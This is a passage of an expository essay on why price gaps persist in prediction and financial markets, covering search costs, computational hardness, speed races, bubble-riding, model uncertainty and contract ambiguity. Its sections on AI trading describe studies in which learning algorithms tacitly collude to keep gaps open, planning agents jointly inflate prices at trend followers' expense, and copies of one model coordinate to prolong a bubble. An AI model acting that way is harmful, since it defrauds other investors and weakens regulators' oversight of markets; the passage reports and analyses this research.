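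Comparing different gaps is more informative. Shi and Zhai found that gaps lasted longer and attracted fewer traders where the relations between contracts cost more to discover and the trades cost more to carry out. This is what one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz, although the two costs may be hard to separate. An obscure link between two contracts costs more to find, and obscure contracts may also have fewer people willing to trade them.

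### When checking becomes a hard problem

A trader can check two contracts by hand, but the number of possible outcomes can double with each yes-or-no event the contracts depend on. A knockout tournament of 64 teams has 63 games, so it has about 9 quintillion possible results.

Checking whether a profit is certain can be difficult even for a computer. Suppose there are 100 contracts and each pays $1 if at least one of three things happens. One might pay if inflation exceeds 3 percent, or France wins the World Cup, or the Senate rejects a certain bill. The contracts share many events, and some pay if an event happens while others pay if it doesn't. Each contract costs 99.5 cents, so buying NO on all 100 costs 50 cents. The trader is certain to profit if no possible outcome would make all 100 contracts pay, because at least one NO contract must then pay $1.

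To know whether this trade is safe, the trader has to find out whether any outcome satisfies all 100 conditions at once. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also provide one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

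Many researchers had also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed for the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of events. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found. The hypothesis was stronger than the claim that no polynomial-time method exists, so refuting it does not settle P versus NP.

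The hardest consistency checks therefore need less time than many researchers had believed, but they may still take far too long. Suppose, for illustration, that a method takes 2^√n steps for n events. This grows more slowly than any exponential, yet 10,000 events would require 2^100 steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer performing a billion billion steps a second. The refutation leaves 3-SAT NP-hard, and it doesn't help anyone work out how two contracts are related from reading their rules.

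NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 88,000 trades from a play-money market that Yahoo ran for the 2010 American college basketball tournament. The trades covered about 5,000 contracts, including bets on whether one team would win more games than another. As results came in, the program quickly identified contracts that were already certain to pay or not to pay. Removing every remaining price inconsistency was sometimes too slow, but when it was fast enough, it gave more accurate forecasts than a simpler method that removed only some of them.

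Kroer and colleagues designed a market in which a central program sets all the prices, so the operator can remove inconsistencies before traders profit from them. They wanted the market to reward people for contributing information instead of computation. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the most heavily traded prediction markets use order books, in which traders post their own prices. These markets have no central program to correct prices across separate contracts, so that task is mostly left to arbitrageurs.

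*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) examines an idealised market in which traders bet on mathematical statements. If some polynomial-time method can identify a pattern in the statements, prices must eventually reflect it, because otherwise a trader could use the method to exploit the market. Prices could still miss a pattern that no fast method can find, but no trader could profit from it without a better algorithm.

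Computational hardness is probably not the main obstacle in today's prediction markets. Many of their contracts are related in simple ways, such as one threshold being higher than another, and Shi and Zhai could analyse a quarter of a million contracts with existing methods.

### Races for gaps that everyone can see

Some gaps take no effort to find because specialist firms watch for them all day. Traders can bet on the S&P 500 index through a futures contract in Chicago or a fund traded in New York. The two prices normally move together, but when one jumps, the other takes a moment to follow. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured these delays for the years 2005 to 2011.

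Competition cut the median duration of a gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Budish and colleagues estimated the total profit from this one pair of assets at about $75 million a year.

The profit stayed level because it depends on how far the price jumps when news arrives. For an instant, orders at the old price are still available, and the fastest trader takes them. The second fastest gets nothing, so being a little faster than everyone else is worth a great deal. In 2010 Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

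If the prize is $75 million a year and the necessary equipment costs each firm $5 million, 15 equally fast firms can compete for it and break even. Halving the cost of the equipment makes room for 30 firms but doesn't shrink the gap. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, cheaper research leads more traders to become informed, and each additional informed trader makes the price more accurate.

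The fastest trader's profit comes from traders who post offers and can't withdraw them in time. They protect themselves by charging everyone a little more. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Traders whose orders arrived in the same period would have to compete by offering a better price.

Ordinary trading records show who won a race but not who else took part. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained London Stock Exchange data that included failed attempts. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about half the smallest amount by which a price can change,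 but races made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

Greater intelligence can help an agent design faster equipment, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light, which takes almost 4 milliseconds to get from Chicago to New York. A language model responds far too slowly to compete in a race that lasts microseconds. It could still write programs that are fast enough, and it might have time to trade directly on a 16-second price gap between two basketball contracts.

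### Cheap search and equal rivals

AI reduces the cost of search more directly than it reduces most other frictions. Suppose a person takes five minutes to compare two markets and earns $60 an hour, so each comparison costs $5. In the election data, about one pair in 3,600 passed the final check. Checking every pair would therefore pay only if the pairs that passed were worth nearly $18,000 each on average. If a language model could compare two markets for one cent with the same success, $36 would be enough. The $18,000 figure is too high, since an expert would dismiss most pairs at a glance, but the model would still make many small gaps worth looking for.

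Language models already find such gaps. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Gemini 3, while forecasting rainfall, found that the market gave more than 3 inches a higher probability than more than 2 inches, which is impossible because any rainfall above 3 inches is also above 2. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025) also uses AI to look for looser connections, such as events whose probabilities tend to rise together.

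Even at one cent a pair, comparing every pair among 255,000 contracts would cost about $325 million, because there are more than 32 billion pairs. An agent would have to group the contracts first, for instance by subject and date, and would miss some links between groups. A cleverer agent could choose better groups, which might save it more than additional computing power would.

An agent that can find gaps easily will profit less from them if its rivals can too. An agent that alone knew about the linked election contracts could buy them for 88 cents and keep the 12-cent profit. If a rival discovered the same link, it could offer 89 cents and still gain 11. The agents would keep outbidding each other until the remaining profit just covered fees, waiting and the search itself. In Shi and Zhai's simulation, the 3.5 percent a week went to a single arbitrageur, and ten of them could not each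 have earned that much.

An agent's profit therefore depends on its lead over its rivals. A developer that kept its best model to itself could profit from gaps that no other system could find, at least until competitors caught up. Once everyone could buy access to a similar model, the same ability would earn much less. McLean and Pontiff's results suggest that a trader with a secret method should also avoid publishing the gaps it finds.

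A thousand copies of one agent could divide up the contracts and share what they found. The group would then need only one search per discovery, whereas each informed trader in Grossman and Stiglitz's model has to pay for information separately. But if the copies worked for a thousand different owners, they would probably find many of the same gaps around the same time and compete for them. In a race, one copy would take the whole gain. If the copies outbid each other, most of the gain would go to the people selling the contracts. Either way, the gap would close, even though most of the copies would earn almost nothing from finding it.

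## Waiting for other traders to act

A trader who reaches a small price gap first can often take the whole profit, but closing a large one may take more money than any one trader has. Someone who bets alone against an overpriced stock market hardly moves the price and has to keep the position open until enough others join in, so the best time to bet depends on when others do.

*Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) calls this uncertainty about when others will act "synchronization risk". In its model, traders learn of a price gap one after another, and keeping a position open has a running cost, such as the fee for borrowed shares. A trader who expects the others to act late therefore has a reason to wait too.

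### Riding a bubble

In a bubble, waiting can be profitable in itself. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, model a share price that grows faster than the safe rate of interest. At first, good news about the companies justifies this growth, but after some random date fundamental value grows only at the rate of interest. The price keeps rising as fast as before because overconfident investors believe in a "new economy" and keep buying.

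Arbitrageurs notice the change one after another, and none knows whether they noticed it early or late. Each can take only a limited position. The bubble bursts when a certain fraction of them have sold, because the overconfident investors cannot absorb any more shares. If too few sell, it bursts for other reasons when it reaches some maximum size.

The model leaves out the frictions that restrain arbitrageurs in most other models. Its arbitrageurs don't mind risk, have no deadline, and together have enough money to correct the price.

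Suppose the price grows 4 percent a month faster than the safe rate, and in any month there is a 1 percent chance that the justified growth will end. After it ends, the arbitrageurs learn of it at a steady pace over 24 months. The bubble bursts when 75 percent of them have sold, and that many know after 18 months.

If every arbitrageur sold on learning of the bubble, it would burst after 18 months, when 51 percent of the price was excess. An arbitrageur who has just learned of it may be the first to know, or may be the one whose sale will burst it. In the model, this uncertainty makes the chance of a crash in the next month about 6 percent. Staying invested for that month carries an expected crash loss of 6 percent of 51 percent, or about 3 percent of the price, and earns an extra 4 percent if the bubble survives, so waiting is more profitable than selling.

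If everyone waits, the bubble has more time to grow and the crash will be larger. Waiting longer stops being worthwhile when

chance of a crash in the next month × share of the price lost = extra growth in a month

In the example, the two sides are equal when a crash would cut the price by 66 percent. Each arbitrageur waits about nine months after learning of the bubble before selling, and the bubble bursts after about 27 months. By then, every arbitrageur has known about it for at least three months. Those who learned of it in the first 18 months sell in time, but the last quarter to learn of it still hold their shares when the price collapses. Abreu and Brunnermeier call the lack of synchronization a blessing for arbitrageurs, since it lets them profit from the bubble while it grows.

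The general formula for the size of the crash is

share of the price lost = (g − r)(1 − e^(−λd))/λ

where g − r is the extra growth, λ is the chance per month that justified growth ends, and d is the time until enough arbitrageurs know. If the arbitrageurs all learned of the bubble within four months instead of 24, d would be three months. The bubble would burst soon afterwards and take away only 12 percent of the price. If learning took 48 months, too few would sell in time to burst it at all, and it would grow to its maximum size.

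The model assumes that arbitrageurs cannot detect each other's sales until the bubble bursts. If each sale lowered the price a little and nothing else moved it, the first dip would reveal when the bubble had begun. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge this and expect that random price movements would hide the sales well enough to preserve their main results, but they don't prove it.

### When everyone knows that everyone knows

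A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the example, after 18 months enough arbitrageurs know about the bubble to burst it. But it would take 36 months for enough of them to know that enough of them know, and the crash comes before that.

If the date on which the bubble had to end were common knowledge, the bubble could not last. Every arbitrageur would plan to sell just before that date, so each would do better by selling slightly earlier than the rest. The same reasoning applies to that earlier date and to every date before it.

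Arbitrageurs cannot coordinate their selling around a known date, because if they all expected a mass sale on a Friday, each would want to sell on Thursday. An unexpected event works better because nobody can sell ahead of it. News that many arbitrageurs notice at once can make them sell together, even if it contains little information about the shares' value. This may explain why markets sometimes react violently to minor news. The arbitrageurs also need to pay attention to the same news. Abreu and Brunnermeier observe that traders in American markets followed trade figures closely in the 1980s, but in the late 1990s ignored them and reacted to statements by Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve.

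A joint sale can fail if too few arbitrageurs know about the bubble. Arbitrageurs then learn that the bubble is younger than they had feared, and even those who sold before the news buy their shares back. A failed joint sale therefore strengthens the bubble for a while.

### Hedge funds before the crash of 2000

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined whether hedge funds rode the technology bubble of the late 1990s. They identified the funds' holdings from the quarterly reports that institutions with more than $100 million in American shares must file. They concentrated on technology shares with very high prices relative to sales, which rose about fourfold before the peak in March 2000 and then fell sharply. In a presentation of the study, they cite an estimate that internet share prices implied earnings growth of about 3,000 percent in ten years.

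Until at least the peak, hedge funds held a larger fraction of their portfolios in these shares than the market as a whole did. They reduced their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, and so avoided much of the crash. This timing suggests that they understood the danger, although quarterly reports can't show exactly when a fund sold. The reports also leave out short sales, so a fund that owned some technology shares might have been betting against others, but Franzoni notes that there was no evidence that hedge funds increased their short positions.

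Stanley Druckenmiller managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros and knew that technology shares were overvalued. When asked why the fund had not sold them earlier, he replied, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000. Tiger, the fund whose investors left before the crash, had sold all its technology shares by June 1999, about nine months too early.

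Tiger's fate makes the evidence harder to interpret. A manager might hold overpriced shares to wait for other arbitrageurs to sell, as in the model, or because investors leave funds that lag behind the market, and the holdings would look the same either way. A later study, *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), found that many kinds of institutions sold technology shares when prices turned in March 2000, while individuals bought them faster than before. This fits the model's prediction that a bubble ends when informed traders sell together, but it doesn't show whether they had been waiting for each other.

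### When similar funds sell together

Traders who act at the same time can also push prices away from fundamental value. In the week of August 6, 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered sudden losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had no records of the funds' trades, so they studied the episode by simulating a simple strategy of the same general kind. The strategy bought shares that had recently done badly and sold short those that had done well. It lost nearly 7 percent in three days, then regained most of that on the fourth.

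Khandani and Lo suggested that at least one large fund had closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. That meant selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had sold short, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. This led some of them to close their positions too, much as in a margin spiral. The quick recovery supports this explanation, since bad news about the companies would probably have had a lasting effect.

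The funds had studied similar data with similar methods and ended up with many of the same positions, without needing to communicate or even know about each other. Copies of one AI model could easily do the same.

### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Informed traders can also coordinate to keep a gap open. Suppose two speculators know an asset is worth $12 more than other investors expect. Each share either of them buys raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

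| Shares bought | Gap left after trading | Profit of first speculator | Profit of second speculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | $4.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 and 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 and 300 | $4.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If each speculator chooses its best order given the other's, both buy 400 shares. They would earn more by buying only 300 each, as a cartel would, but then either could gain $225 by raising its own order to 450. Regulators have generally assumed that human traders cannot resist this temptation for long without an explicit agreement.

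In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading algorithms could collude without any agreement. In their simulated market, two speculators know what an asset will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more of it when the price is low. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them, and then sets the price. The asset expires at the end of each period, and a new one replaces it.

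Each speculator is a program that uses Q-learning, a basic form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table that estimates how much each of 15 possible orders will earn in each situation. A situation consists of the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. After every trade, the program adjusts one estimate slightly towards the latest result. It usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, though less often over time.

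The two programs never exchange messages, and each tries to maximise only its own profit, but they use the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market they studied, and continued each session until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

The programs often earned more than competing speculators would have. Where there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, they did this by punishing each other for buying more than usual. Each could detect when the other had probably done so by comparing the last price with the asset's value. Both then placed larger orders for a while, which reduced their profits. In the example above, each period of competition costs a speculator $200 compared with holding back. Two such periods outweigh a one-time gain of $225, unless the speculator is very impatient.

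When random trading is heavy, a speculator can no longer reliably tell from the price what the other one did. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational speculators could not then sustain collusion through this kind of punishment. The programs still held back, because of a flaw in how they learned.

Suppose a large order earns 100 on average and a small one earns 95, and the program gives each new result a weight of 1 percent in its estimates. If a large order loses 900 because of an unlucky burst of random trading, the program's estimate for large orders falls from 100 to 90. The program switches to the small order and may never try the large one often enough to correct the mistake. A lucky result does less harm, because the program keeps placing the large order and later results bring the estimate back down. Results vary more for large orders, so the programs are more likely to abandon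 them.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Collusion appeared when random trading was light or heavy, but not at levels in between. In both cases, prices reflected less of what the speculators knew. In Dou and colleagues' theory, either kind of collusion weakens as the number of speculators grows. Because the punishment strategy relies on future losses, patience helps to sustain it, but patience makes little difference to the learning error.

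Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that traders cannot collude without an agreement or any intent to do wrong. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would under competition and any of them could make a short-term gain at the others' expense. Brown's objection matters for the law, but the gap stays wider than it would under competition whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

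A more serious doubt is whether the result would carry over to real markets. The programs needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade a second during normal market hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years. A firm could first train its program in a simulation, but the program would then learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, which might differ from real ones. Goldstein argues that such experiments are credible because algorithms, unlike human subjects, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. This is a reasonable point about algorithms, but it doesn't show that a real market resembles the simulated one, where the same two speculators trade under unchanging conditions.

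How well AI investors coordinate also depends on the type of AI. In *Ex Machina*, simulated investors choose whether to withdraw from a mutual fund early, and early withdrawals hurt those who stay. Q-learning investors coordinated with one another but withdrew too readily, which made the fund more fragile. Investors based on large language models understood the situation better, but their beliefs differed and they coordinated less well.

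### Speculators that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs take the asset's value as given and decide how much to trade on it. More advanced programs can plan a sequence of trades that first moves the price and then profits from the movement. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with a few informed speculators and a group of trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The market also has arbitrageurs, but constraints limit how strongly they can trade against the speculators.

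Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy at an average of $108, and their purchases attract trend followers, who push the price to $120. If the speculators then sell together at an average of $115, they make $7 a share, mostly at the trend followers' expense.

This takes more coordination than holding back on orders. When the price reaches $120, a speculator who sells everything at once might make $12 a share and leave the other to sell at $105, for a loss of $3. A plan that suited both speculators at the start may break down once the bubble is large. Punishment is also a weak deterrent when no large bubble forms, because a speculator who breaks the plan has little to lose.

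In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems without communicating. According to Goldstein, they used something like a more complex version of the punishment strategy from the earlier experiments. After a rise in fundamental value, they bought together, drove the price higher than the news justified, and gradually sold. Simple Q-learning programs did not produce this pattern. The effect was destabilising when trend following was strong.

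De Long and colleagues had described a similar scheme in 1990, in which rational speculators buy on good news because they expect trend followers to buy after them. Here the informed traders create the bubble, whereas in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model arbitrageurs only ride one that others keep going. The scheme works only if constraints keep other arbitrageurs from selling at $120. If they had ample money and were willing to bear the risk, they would sell as the price passed $110 and spoil the plan.

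### Copies with one owner or many

A large group of copies could remove much of the uncertainty in the bubble model. If one copy noticed that a price had departed from fundamental value, it could tell all the others, and each would know that the rest had received the same message. If all the arbitrageurs in the earlier example learned of the bubble within a day instead of 24 months, the formula would give a crash of only about 0.1 percent. Copies that traded for separate accounts would each try to sell first, and the bubble would end almost immediately.

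Copies that traded for a single owner might instead prolong the bubble. Arbitrageurs in the model sell because they fear that others will sell first, but an owner who controlled most of the arbitrage capital would have little reason to fear this. Suppose the bubble in the example would burst by itself when it reached 80 percent of the price, which would take about 40 months. An owner who knew when it had begun could hold shares until just before then and sell as many as the overconfident investors would buy. Better coordination would therefore make the mispricing larger and extend the bubble from 27 months to about 40.

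Copies could also hold back without any threat of punishment. In the table above, an agent that expects its rival to stay at 300 shares gains by ordering 450. But an agent that expects an identical copy to reason as it does might compare only the cases in which both place the same order. If both order 450, each makes just $1,350, so 300 is the best choice. Heavy random trading would not disrupt this cooperation, because neither copy needs to check what the other did. The copies must, however, have the same information and goals, and be right about how similar they are.

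It is unclear how often AI traders would be similar enough to coordinate. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, points out that many rely on similar underlying models, which should make coordination easier. But when people began to study the board game Go with AI, their play became more varied. Two copies of one model can also make different choices if their owners give them different data or instructions.

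When agents have separate owners, each owner again has an incentive to abandon the cartel. In the table, an owner whose agent holds back can earn an extra $225 by quietly instructing it to order more, which shrinks the gap from $6 to $4.50. Competition between owners is most likely to break up a cartel when there are many owners, they can change their agents in secret, and prices are too noisy to reveal the change.

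Trading programs that each pursue their own profit may still hold back, as those in Dou and colleagues' simulations did. When allowed to choose how sophisticated their own learning should be, the programs often settled on a cruder method, although any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. Brunnermeier suggests that regulators could make collusion harder by requiring a variety of AI designs, executing orders in batches, and publishing less detailed trading data, so that a trader who stopped colluding would be harder to identify and punish.

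The funds that lost money in August 2007 belonged to competing firms, so separate ownership did not prevent the losses. If a thousand owners used copies of one model with the same limits on losses, a single price fall could make all the copies sell at once and widen the price gap.

Competition can also bring back the delay in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Rival owners have reason to keep their discoveries secret, so their agents may learn of a bubble months apart, and each may then stay invested for a while before selling.

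## Not knowing whether the gain is real

In most of the models discussed so far, arbitrageurs know exactly what an asset is worth and worry only about when its price will reflect that value. Real traders have to estimate the value, and some of the gaps they see between price and value exist only because their estimate is wrong. A trader who can't tell these gaps from real ones may leave both alone.

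### Known and unknown odds

A roulette player faces risk in the narrow sense, not knowing where the ball will land but knowing the odds. Traders seldom know the odds, a problem economists call model uncertainty. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* divides this problem into ambiguity and misspecification. Under ambiguity, people have several models of the world and don't know how much weight to give each. Under misspecification, every model they have may be wrong in ways they can't specify.

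Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) describes a version of his experiment in which an urn contains 100 balls, some red and some blue, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on drawing a red ball, and they also prefer the coin to a bet on blue. No single probability can explain both choices, since red and blue can't both have less than an even chance.

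A range of probabilities can explain these choices. Someone might think the chance of red lies between one-third and two-thirds, and judge each bet by the least favourable probability in that range. They would then treat a bet on either colour as having a one-in-three chance of winning, so they would prefer a bet on the coin.

### Fair value depends on a model

Suppose a share will pay $110 on average in a year. If its risk justifies a return of 10 percent, it is worth $100 today, so a trader who sees it selling for $95.65 may conclude that it is 4 percent too cheap. But if the risk justifies a return of 15 percent, $95.65 is the right price.

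Any test of whether a price is wrong is therefore also a test of the model used to calculate the right price. Eugene Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem, and it affects many of the patterns that seem to offer easy profits. For example, shares that have recently done well tend to keep doing well for a while. This may be a mispricing, or recent success may make a share riskier. Gromb and Vayanos report that economists have tried to explain such patterns by risk, but that no explanation yet accounts for the full size of all of them. The problem is much smaller for twin shares such as Royal Dutch and Shell, because every standard model implies that claims to the same payments should cost the same.

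Traders in British government bonds in the mid-2000s had a harder time telling whether a gain was real. In late 2003, inflation-linked bonds maturing in 2016 and 2035 had about the same yield. By January 2006, the 2035 bond yielded 0.49 percentage points less than the 2016 bond. Under one standard theory, long-term yields reflect the short-term rates investors expect, so investors seemed to expect much lower rates after 2016. Gromb and Vayanos find it more plausible that pension funds had pushed up the price of long-term bonds by buying them in response to a pension reform. The government also took this view and agreed in 2005 to issue bonds lasting up to 50 years.

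If pension funds had pushed up the price, a trader could expect to profit by selling the 2035 bond short. If investors instead expected lower rates, and were right, there was nothing to gain. The trader could not tell from the yields alone which explanation was true.

### A range of prices without trade

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, showed that a trader who is averse to unknown odds will neither buy nor sell an asset within a certain range of prices. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, illustrate this with an asset that pays either 1 or 3. If the chance of the higher payment is q, then

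expected gain from buying = 1 + 2q − price

expected gain from selling short = price − (1 + 2q)

Suppose the trader believes only that q lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The worst case for a buyer is q = 0.4, when the average payoff is 1.80, and the worst case for a short seller is q = 0.7, when it is 2.40. A trader who guards against the worst case therefore buys only below 1.80 and sells short only above 2.40. Between these prices, the trader does nothing, because either trade would lose money on average for some value of q in the range.

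A trader who was sure that q was 0.55 would value the asset at 2.10, buy at any lower price and sell short at any higher one. Ordinary risk aversion would make these trades smaller but not prevent them, because a small enough trade carries hardly any risk. The fear that a gap will widen usually has the same effect. Doubt about the odds, however, can prevent even the smallest trade.

The width of the no-trade interval equals the difference between the two payments multiplied by the width of the range of probabilities, here 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If better information narrowed the probabilities to between 0.5 and 0.6, the interval would shrink to prices between 2.00 and 2.20.

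The result applies to a trader who starts with a safe holding. Someone who already owned the asset and judged it by its worst case, 1.80, would sell it at 2.00. Aversion to doubt therefore favours the position that seems safest, even when reaching it requires a trade.

### Preparing for the worst plausible model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, a method from engineering, to economic decisions. The decision maker starts from a best guess about how the world works and considers other models close to it. They find the model that would give the worst result for each possible action, then pick the action whose worst result is best. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) describes this as a game against "a perverse nature" that chooses the worst model in response to each decision.

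Epstein and Schneider work out what an investor would do who wants the average logarithm of wealth to be as high as possible, as in Kelly's rule. An asset is expected to earn a premium of m over a safe investment, but the true premium could be higher or lower by as much as d. The variance of the return is σ². If m is positive, the best position is

share of wealth = (m − d)/σ², or nothing if d is at least as large as m

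With a premium of 4 percent, a standard deviation of 20 percent and no doubt about the premium, the investor puts all of their wealth into the asset. They put in 25 percent if the premium could be 3 points lower, and nothing if it could be 4 points lower. Doubling the variance only halves the position.

In another version of the rule, the imaginary opponent can choose any model but pays a penalty for moving away from the best guess. A parameter θ sets the penalty and so measures the investor's trust in that guess. If returns follow a normal distribution, the opponent's best reply is to lower the premium by the investor's share multiplied by σ²/θ. A larger position therefore provokes a worse model, and the investor's best choice becomes

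share of wealth = m/[σ²(1 + 1/θ)]

In the same example with θ = 1, if an investor put everything into the asset, the opponent would wipe out the whole premium. If the investor put in half, a premium of 2 percent would remain, and half is the best fraction to invest at that premium. This version of the rule shrinks the position but never reduces it to zero. Epstein and Schneider point out that in most financial choices it has the same effect as greater aversion to risk. Still, *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing* finds that the rule cuts the demand for stocks dramatically.

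*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of caution. Its decision maker has a set of models with some scientific basis but fears that none of them is correct. Suppose these models put the premium between 3 and 5 percent. An investor who trusted the set would plan for 3 percent and invest 75 percent of their wealth. One who also feared misspecification, with θ = 1, would allow for an even lower premium and invest only 37.5 percent.

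### What caution costs

A Bayesian, who assigns a probability to every model and acts on the average, would object that this caution wastes money. If the trader in Dow and Werlang's setting gives equal weight to 0.4 and 0.7, the asset is worth 2.10 on average, and refusing to buy it at 2.00 gives up an expected gain of 0.10. Refusing a thousand similar assets gives up an expected 100. In Epstein and Schneider's model, a cautious investor offered many such assets still buys none, even if their uncertainties are unrelated.

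The force of this objection depends on whether the trader's errors are independent. If they are, most will cancel out across a thousand assets and the Bayesian will probably earn close to 100. But if one mistake affects every estimate and the true chance is 0.4 each time, the Bayesian will lose about 200.

Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), adds that worst-case reasoning can make someone accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 40 to 70 percent chance of happening, and owns one ticket that pays $1 if it happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. In the worst case the first ticket is worth 40 cents and the second 30. An owner who considered each sale separately would accept 41 cents for the first and 31 for the second, selling a certain dollar for 72 cents. A buyer who reasoned the same way would turn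 down both tickets at those prices and miss a riskless gain of 28 cents.

Someone who considered both tickets together would not make this mistake. Epstein and Schneider also describe versions of worst-case reasoning in which a plan made at the start remains the best one later, so later decisions don't contradict earlier ones. They deny that the approach is paranoid, because the range of probabilities considered need not include every logically possible one. They consider it irrational to act on poor information as though it were good.

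Hansen and Sargent reply in part by showing that a robust decision maker acts like a Bayesian with a particular pessimistic belief. In the investment example with θ = 1, the decision maker acts as if the premium were 2 percent instead of 4. Sims accepts worst-case calculations as a way to find such beliefs, as long as people then ask whether the beliefs make sense.

*Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* (Kuester and Wieland, 2005) used four models that the European Central Bank relied on for policy analysis. It found that full insurance against the worst of them reduced expected performance only moderately, and that a Bayesian would choose the same policy only by giving a great deal of weight to one of the four. Caution may affect a trader's expected profit quite differently, but a trader could also ask how much expected profit such insurance would give up, and how much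 weight one model would need to justify the same choice.

Sims also warns that researchers tend to allow for small, convenient uncertainties and ignore large ones. For instance, three studies of monetary policy allowed for errors in the estimated strength of various effects but ignored the danger of interest rates falling to zero and leaving the central bank unable to control prices. An arbitrageur could likewise allow for a small error in an expected return without checking whether two contracts pay out on the same event.

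### Why the offer is still there

The fact that a gain is still available can be evidence that it isn't real. Suppose a trader is 90 percent sure that a gain is real, then learns that ten other skilled traders have looked at it and left it alone. Each had a 30 percent chance of taking the gain if it was real, and no chance of taking it if it was false. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten would pass up a real gain was less than 3 percent. The probability that the gain is real therefore falls from 90 percent to about 20 percent.

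Other traders' inaction suggests that a gain is not real only if they were able to take it. In March 2000, many professionals did not trade on the price gap between Palm and 3Com because they could not borrow Palm shares, not because they doubted the arithmetic. A trader with rare ability or unusual access can also infer less from other people's inaction.

The other party to a trade may know more too. Suppose a contract has a 60 percent chance of paying $1 and someone offers to sell it for 50 cents. Ordinary sellers need cash and would make this offer in any case, but informed sellers know the outcome and sell only when the contract will pay nothing. If a share s of potential sellers are informed, a contract that someone offers for sale is worth

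value = 0.6(1 − s)/(1 − 0.6s)

If a fifth of the sellers are informed, the contract is worth about 55 cents and the offer is still good, but if half are informed, it is worth only 43 cents. The buyer should refuse whenever more than a third are informed.

Economists call this adverse selection, because the offers that reach a buyer are worse on average than offers picked at random. Greater ability helps a buyer estimate the original 60 percent, but the buyer must also estimate what the seller knows. The same reasoning applies outside markets. An unprotected server may be an oversight or a decoy that a security team set up to catch intruders.

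### Contracts that look identical

Prediction markets describe events in ordinary language, and each platform writes its own rules. Two contracts with nearly the same title may use different sources, deadlines or dispute procedures. On Polymarket, a proposed result becomes final unless someone challenges it within two hours, whereas on Kalshi a committee decides the result.

Gebele and Matthes found that both platforms offered contracts on the highest temperature in New York. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different temperature. Suppose a trader buys YES on Kalshi for 45 cents and NO on Polymarket for 50, both on whether the temperature will exceed 85 degrees. The trader expects to receive $1 for 95 cents, but is betting on the difference between the two stations' readings. If Central Park reaches 84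 degrees and LaGuardia reaches 86, neither contract pays and the trader loses the 95 cents. If the readings are the other way round, both contracts pay.

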